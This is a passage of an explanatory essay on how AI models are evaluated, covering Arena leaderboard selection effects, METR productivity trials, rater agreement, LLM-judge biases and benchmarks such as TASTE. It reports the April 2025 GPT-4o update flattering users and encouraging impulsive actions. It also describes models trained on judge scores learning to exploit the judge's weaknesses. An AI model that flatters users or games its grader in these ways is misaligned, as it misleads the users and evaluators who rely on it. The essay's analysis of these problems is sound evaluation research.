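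The highest of many ratings tends to be too high even if every version is equally good, as with the best of GPT-6 Astra's six scores on ARC-AGI-3. Here, the ratings vary by chance with which users voted and what they asked. The table gives an invented example in which every version has a true rating of 1200 and a typical error of 11 points.

| Versions tested | Average of the best rating |
|---|---|
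| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1217 |
| 27 | 1222 |

An extra 22 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equally rated model from 50% to only about 53%, but could move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

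They also submitted two different versions of a larger model. Cohere had considered the two about equally good, but they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap was probably luck, but voters may also have preferred one version.

The study's estimates of the total advantage are less convincing. Its summary of a simulation says testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but the main text says testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ.

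Singh and colleagues also objected that the site shared its data unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To test whether such data helps, they raised its share of a model's training material from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

### Arena's reply and what changed

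Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, at least twice as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also argued that the training experiment didn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, because it used ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge.

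Arena said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes its best result is taking advantage of that error. Arena's better argument is that the advantage fades. Votes cast after the company chooses which result to publish can't have influenced the choice, so they pull the rating back towards its true value. If a model starts 22 points too high and then collects as many new votes as it had before, the error should fall to about 11 points. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrived.

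In September 2025 the site began marking the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on it after its release. It also started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The rules as of April 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let every developer test several versions and see the results in private. The site now keeps a public list of the models it retires, but it has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every result.

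More votes can correct for luck, but not for a developer that designs a model to please voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry is an example. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The site then added the version that people could download.

Arena has also tried to improve the questions and reduce its dependence on votes. Since November 2025 it has published a separate ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts, which it selects for depth and specificity. People who ask such questions probably know more about the subject, though Arena doesn't say that it checks this. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by what users do during longer tasks, such as downloading a file, trying again or showing disapproval.

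These signals can also mislead. Steerability, for example, originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 so that getting a request right the first time counts.

Arena is now a company, and it has a financial interest in the developers it ranks because they buy evaluations from it. It also sells evaluations to other businesses, and in June 2026 it reported revenue running at $100 million a year. The code behind its rankings and some of its data are public, so outsiders can partly check the rankings.

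### The update that users liked

The clearest case of users preferring a worse model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

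Part of the cause was probably a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive response from users.

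OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting tests and user ratings overrule what he calls the "vibe checks". OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to hold back a release if testers have a bad impression of it, even when the A/B results look good.

The episode counts in favour of informal judgement by experienced people, who noticed something that every formal measure had missed. But their warning was vague. None explicitly reported flattery during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine, so it's unclear how far to trust such feelings in future.

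GPT-4o's sycophancy is evidence against relying on ordinary users' informal judgement, at least when they rate one answer at a time. A person who gets an encouraging reply to a bad business plan may well press thumbs-up. The harm appears later, or after the model has praised several bad plans in a row. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. Arena's voters also judge answers right after reading them, so their votes could favour flattery for the same reason.

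OpenAI knew within about two days of the full release that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback, while Goedecke needed months for GPT-5. Flattery becomes obvious once enough people compare their conversations, but users can judge a model's skill at hard programming only if they have a hard problem and can check the answer.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Goedecke's preferred test, using a model for real work, depends on people noticing how much it helps them. METR tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a random draw with even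 odds then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

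The programmers recorded how long they spent on each task, and the measured times came from these records. They could evidently keep track of single tasks even though their overall impression was wrong. Anyone who wants to know whether a model saves time would therefore do better to record their hours than to rely on memory.

The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't directly show how well people can compare two models. It also measured time, and a programmer might reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring. But people who mistake a slowdown this large for a speedup are unlikely to notice that one model saves them 5% more time than another. The sample was small, and plausible values for the slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%.

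METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools in a study that began in August 2025. The study included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

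Both new estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much programmers have sped up and is redesigning the study.

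Programmers may have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, and by 12% for tasks that the programmers had predicted would be substantially quicker with AI.

People's estimates have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference could be because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small data set. The survey can't be compared directly with the trials, because it covered different people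 and newer tools, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied.

METR has some reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It now recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers these questions before asking the workers.

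## Whether work without an answer key can be graded reliably

No instrument can measure the quality of an essay the way a stopwatch can measure whether AI saves a programmer time. Two teachers can mark the same essay differently without either making a mistake, because essays, like designs, business plans and research proposals, can be good in many ways. Graders also disagree because of carelessness, such as reading too fast. A score for this kind of work is useful only if other competent graders would have given a similar one.

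### How to measure agreement

The share of cases on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two editors each read the same 100 stories and each accept 90. They accept the same 82 and reject the same 2, so they agree on 84%. But if each had picked 90 stories at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

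$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two editors' kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.11. If each had accepted half the stories, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

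When graders choose the better of two pieces, chance agreement is usually about 50%. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5.

### How a language model grades

Expert graders are expensive, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the marks. In a pairwise comparison, it names the better answer or estimates the chance that the first is better. Rubric marks show where an answer lost points. A pairwise judge doesn't have to decide what deserves a 4 out of 5, but its verdict doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

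Zheng and colleagues, who helped popularise using AI models as graders in 2023, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's judgments of chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Professional work is harder to grade. On GDPval, which tests models on such work, experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time.

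LLM judges also make systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out over many comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives typical sizes for three of them.

| What the judge favours | Size of the bias | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An answer because of its position | 5–15% | Randomise the order |
| The longer answer | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
| Answers from its own model family | 10–25% | Use a judge from another family |

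These ranges are only a rough guide to current judges. The ends of the last range match the figures Zheng and colleagues measured in 2023 for GPT-4 and an early Claude model. They thought they had too little data to be sure the bias was real.

A clean way to measure a judge's bias is to give it pairs that should tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs of identical answers, so any preference must come from their positions. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. A judge that picked the first answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picked the second in 10, and called the rest ties would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Other biases are harder to isolate. In the pairs used to test for a bias toward formatting, the formatted answer always came first, so a judge that only prefers the first answer would seem to prefer formatting unless the testers also swap the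 order.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text and found them even more vulnerable to length than to order. Replacing the model with a person doesn't remove every bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models.

Self-preference is the hardest bias to measure. If a model prefers its own essay to a rival's, the essay may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, so someone has to establish the quality separately. Epoch AI's staff did this by grading work by hand, which is how Hong could say that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Hiding who wrote each answer should help, because labels alone can bias a judge in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce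 Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). But even without labels, a model may still favor writing that resembles its own.

These biases do more damage when developers use a judge's scores as a training reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model can then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving. If the judge scores long answers higher, for example, training will produce longer ones. Mowshowitz suspects something similar of GPT-6.2 Astra. Another LLM judge with the same preferences would not expose the problem.

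### TASTE, a test of judgement about research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can judge open-ended work. It tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The proposals are in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a system's designers had never thought to test. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set alone, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

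Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time (a kappa of about 0.06). Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher who met both conditions had scored one at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77% (a kappa of about 0.54).

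So experienced researchers can agree, but mainly on the clear cases. The 77% is weak evidence about choosing between two decent proposals, because the filters removed most such pairs.

The recorded discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix many of these. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Careful reading can reveal that graders are applying different standards, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

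The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to read 15 proposals individually and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. GDPval's graders took over an hour for each comparison, so slower reading might have raised agreement on TASTE too.

### Why models did badly

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, even though both were among the strongest models on tests of agentic work.

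Some of the errors came from the order of the proposals. Swapping the two changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers used the standard remedy of asking in both orders and averaging the results. This cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a firm opinion, and models whose estimates shifted more with the order still tended to score worse.

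Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they could read the human graders' instructions, which said not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was only 60%, so it must have got roughly four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than the nine expected from guessing. When the researchers hid the question, models got about three more of those 18 pairs right on average, an improvement of 17 percentage points.

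Better instructions helped some models. In a separate comparison, giving Fable 5 the human graders' rubric raised its score from 46% to 60%. Kimi K3 scored 66% with the rubric and examples of past judgements. However, models given examples often seemed to be learning which techniques particular researchers liked. This helps them predict those ten people's judgements but is a poor way to judge research.

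### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, so scores between 40% and 60% are consistent with guessing. Fable 5 scored 60%, at the edge of that range, and was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. Part of the evidence that Fable 5 does better than guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, but both scores come from the same 92 pairs. Some proposals also appear in up to ten pairs, so the set contains less information than 92 independent pairs would.

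Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty in each score at roughly 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models. The lowest score, about 41%, could be due to chance or to the habit of rewarding proposals for answering the question.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is firmer, at 17 points, or about two and a half times its standard error. But the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not, as a reader pointed out in comments on *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, a version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. It also argued that a capable reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time better than a staged debate. Nobody has tested that here, and another reader noted that Fable 5 had written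 little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100% on TASTE, because the labels are themselves opinions. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.77$$

This gives a *p* of about 0.87, so a judge that was always right would match the labels only about 87% of the time. This is a noise ceiling like the one on SWE-bench Verified. If some pairs have no right answer, the 87% figure has no clear meaning.

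*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), another study of proposals, found a smaller gap. It measured how well AI judges and individual human reviewers agreed with a panel of people, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models at 0.42, and individual people averaged 0.57. Ignoring ties, they agreed with the panel on about 71% and 79% of pairs, respectively. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so age alone doesn't explain why newer ones did so badly on TASTE. The two studies used different proposals, graders and filters.

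The study also found that a judge can give scores close to the panel's average and still rank the proposals wrongly. If the panel gives two proposals 3.4 and 3.6 and the judge gives them 3.6 and 3.4, each score is off by only 0.2, but the judge ranks the weaker proposal higher. A small average error therefore doesn't prove that a judge can choose the better of two pieces of work.

### Looking for an answer key

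Some researchers grade models by measured results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and has it design experiments one after another. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments so that the model's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's result. A model that needs half as much as the expert used has a multiplier of 2.

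Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because the test has only eight tasks. A leading model therefore beat the experts on one test of "research taste", while other leading models were barely distinguishable from guessing on TASTE. However, the two tests measure different things. Sherburn counts choosing an interesting problem as part of research taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem and measures the part of taste that has a checkable result.

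*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later papers as an answer key for research proposals. Six models read the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The proposals covered a similar spread of tasks and methods to the papers but rarely contained the same concrete approaches.

This scoring would count a brilliant idea that nobody else had as a miss. As a check, experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The experts could still have misjudged a rare brilliant idea.

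Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, came close to the opposite conclusion in political science. They found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but that the models mostly failed to pick better questions. Both findings could be right, since the fields and the standards of comparison differ. But a reader who had seen only one would be misled about what models in general are bad at.

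Peer review provides another imperfect answer key. For SoundnessBench, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' comments to label 1,099 real research proposals as methodologically sound or not. Reviewers see a finished paper, with results that a proposal doesn't contain, so the researchers also had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the proposal alone. *Idea2Plan* (2025) gives a model the idea behind a successful machine-learning paper and grades the model's research plan against a rubric of key components. It also checks the LLM judges against experts, which any benchmark that relies on such judges needs to do.

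### Measuring style

Style has no answer key either, but researchers can at least describe it consistently. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) first has a language model read pairs of answers from two models and suggest traits on which the answers differ, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of LLM judges then decides which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. The method keeps a trait only if the judges mostly agree and the trait helps tell the models apart. Finally, it tests whether the traits predict which answer people preferred.

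Dunlap and colleagues applied this method to Chatbot Arena conversations that compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with stronger models. Llama came across as friendlier and funnier. The traits predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted people's votes only 61% of the time. The models therefore had recognisable styles, but votes depended mostly on other factors or on tastes that varied from voter to voter. These models are long out of date, though the method would work on new ones.

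*Vibe Checker* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) grades style only where a program can check it. It adds instructions, such as a maximum line length, to existing coding tasks. The instructions come from a list of 30, each with its own automatic check. A model has to write code that both works and follows the added instructions.

Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models. Even the strongest had trouble following several instructions at once, and adding instructions made the models' code less likely to work. A score that combined whether the code worked with whether it followed the instructions matched people's preferences better than either measure alone. This is good evidence that programming benchmarks leave out something users care about and that software can check part of it. The test still doesn't measure whether the code is elegant or does what the user really needed.

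### Grading creative writing

Fiction is a harder case, because a story can follow every instruction and still be dull. Sam Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing test has each model write three pieces for each of 32 prompts. A Claude model scores every piece against a rubric, then compares pieces from similarly ranked models. A program turns the results into Elo-style ratings.

The test uses some of the standard remedies for bias, cutting long pieces to a common maximum length and comparing each pair in both orders. It doesn't correct for a judge's preference for its own style, which matters when Claude models are among the competitors. The ranking also depends on the taste of one judge. Paech publishes the pieces, so readers can see whether they agree with the judge.

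The strongest reason for doubt is that language models have disagreed with professional writers about the quality of stories. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative-writing experts judge 48 stories using 14 yes-or-no questions on matters such as originality and character development. Stories by language models passed far fewer of these tests than stories by professionals. When language models judged the stories using the same questions, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Current judges are much stronger, so this doesn't show that they would fail too. But stronger models have also done badly on TASTE, and anyone who builds a creative writing benchmark needs to show that its current judge agrees with good readers. Even if it does, Burnham's complaint that existing benchmarks are shallow would still apply, because short pieces written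 to a prompt don't test whether a model can sustain a novel.

### Combining programs, models and experts

Every method of grading work without an answer key has drawbacks. A program grades consistently, but it can check only criteria that someone has defined. An expert can notice that a plan is pointless or a story is lifeless, but costs far more and may disagree with other experts. An LLM judge is cheap and can consider almost anything, but its grades can be consistent and still be wrong.

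Combining them is the natural response, and *Vibe Checker* shows that it can work for code. The evidence from 2026 is weaker. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested whether a judge with a rubric matched human taste better than a baseline judge. The researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, since only those could show which was better, and had people rank six attempts at each. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the pairs of attempts that the judges disagreed about. If people had no preference between the judges, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine, so the advantage may be luck.

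In *Beyond Better Ideas*, the AI judges' ratings were closest to people's on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility. A benchmark could therefore use programs to check the facts and the format, an LLM judge to grade clarity, and experts to judge whether the idea is new and would work. Experts would also need to regrade a random sample of the answers the LLM judge graded, because otherwise nobody would notice if a new model had learned to produce answers that the judge overrates. None of these studies has tested the full arrangement against experts working alone, and on TASTE, even the experts agreed only after they had talked to each other and set the doubtful cases aside.
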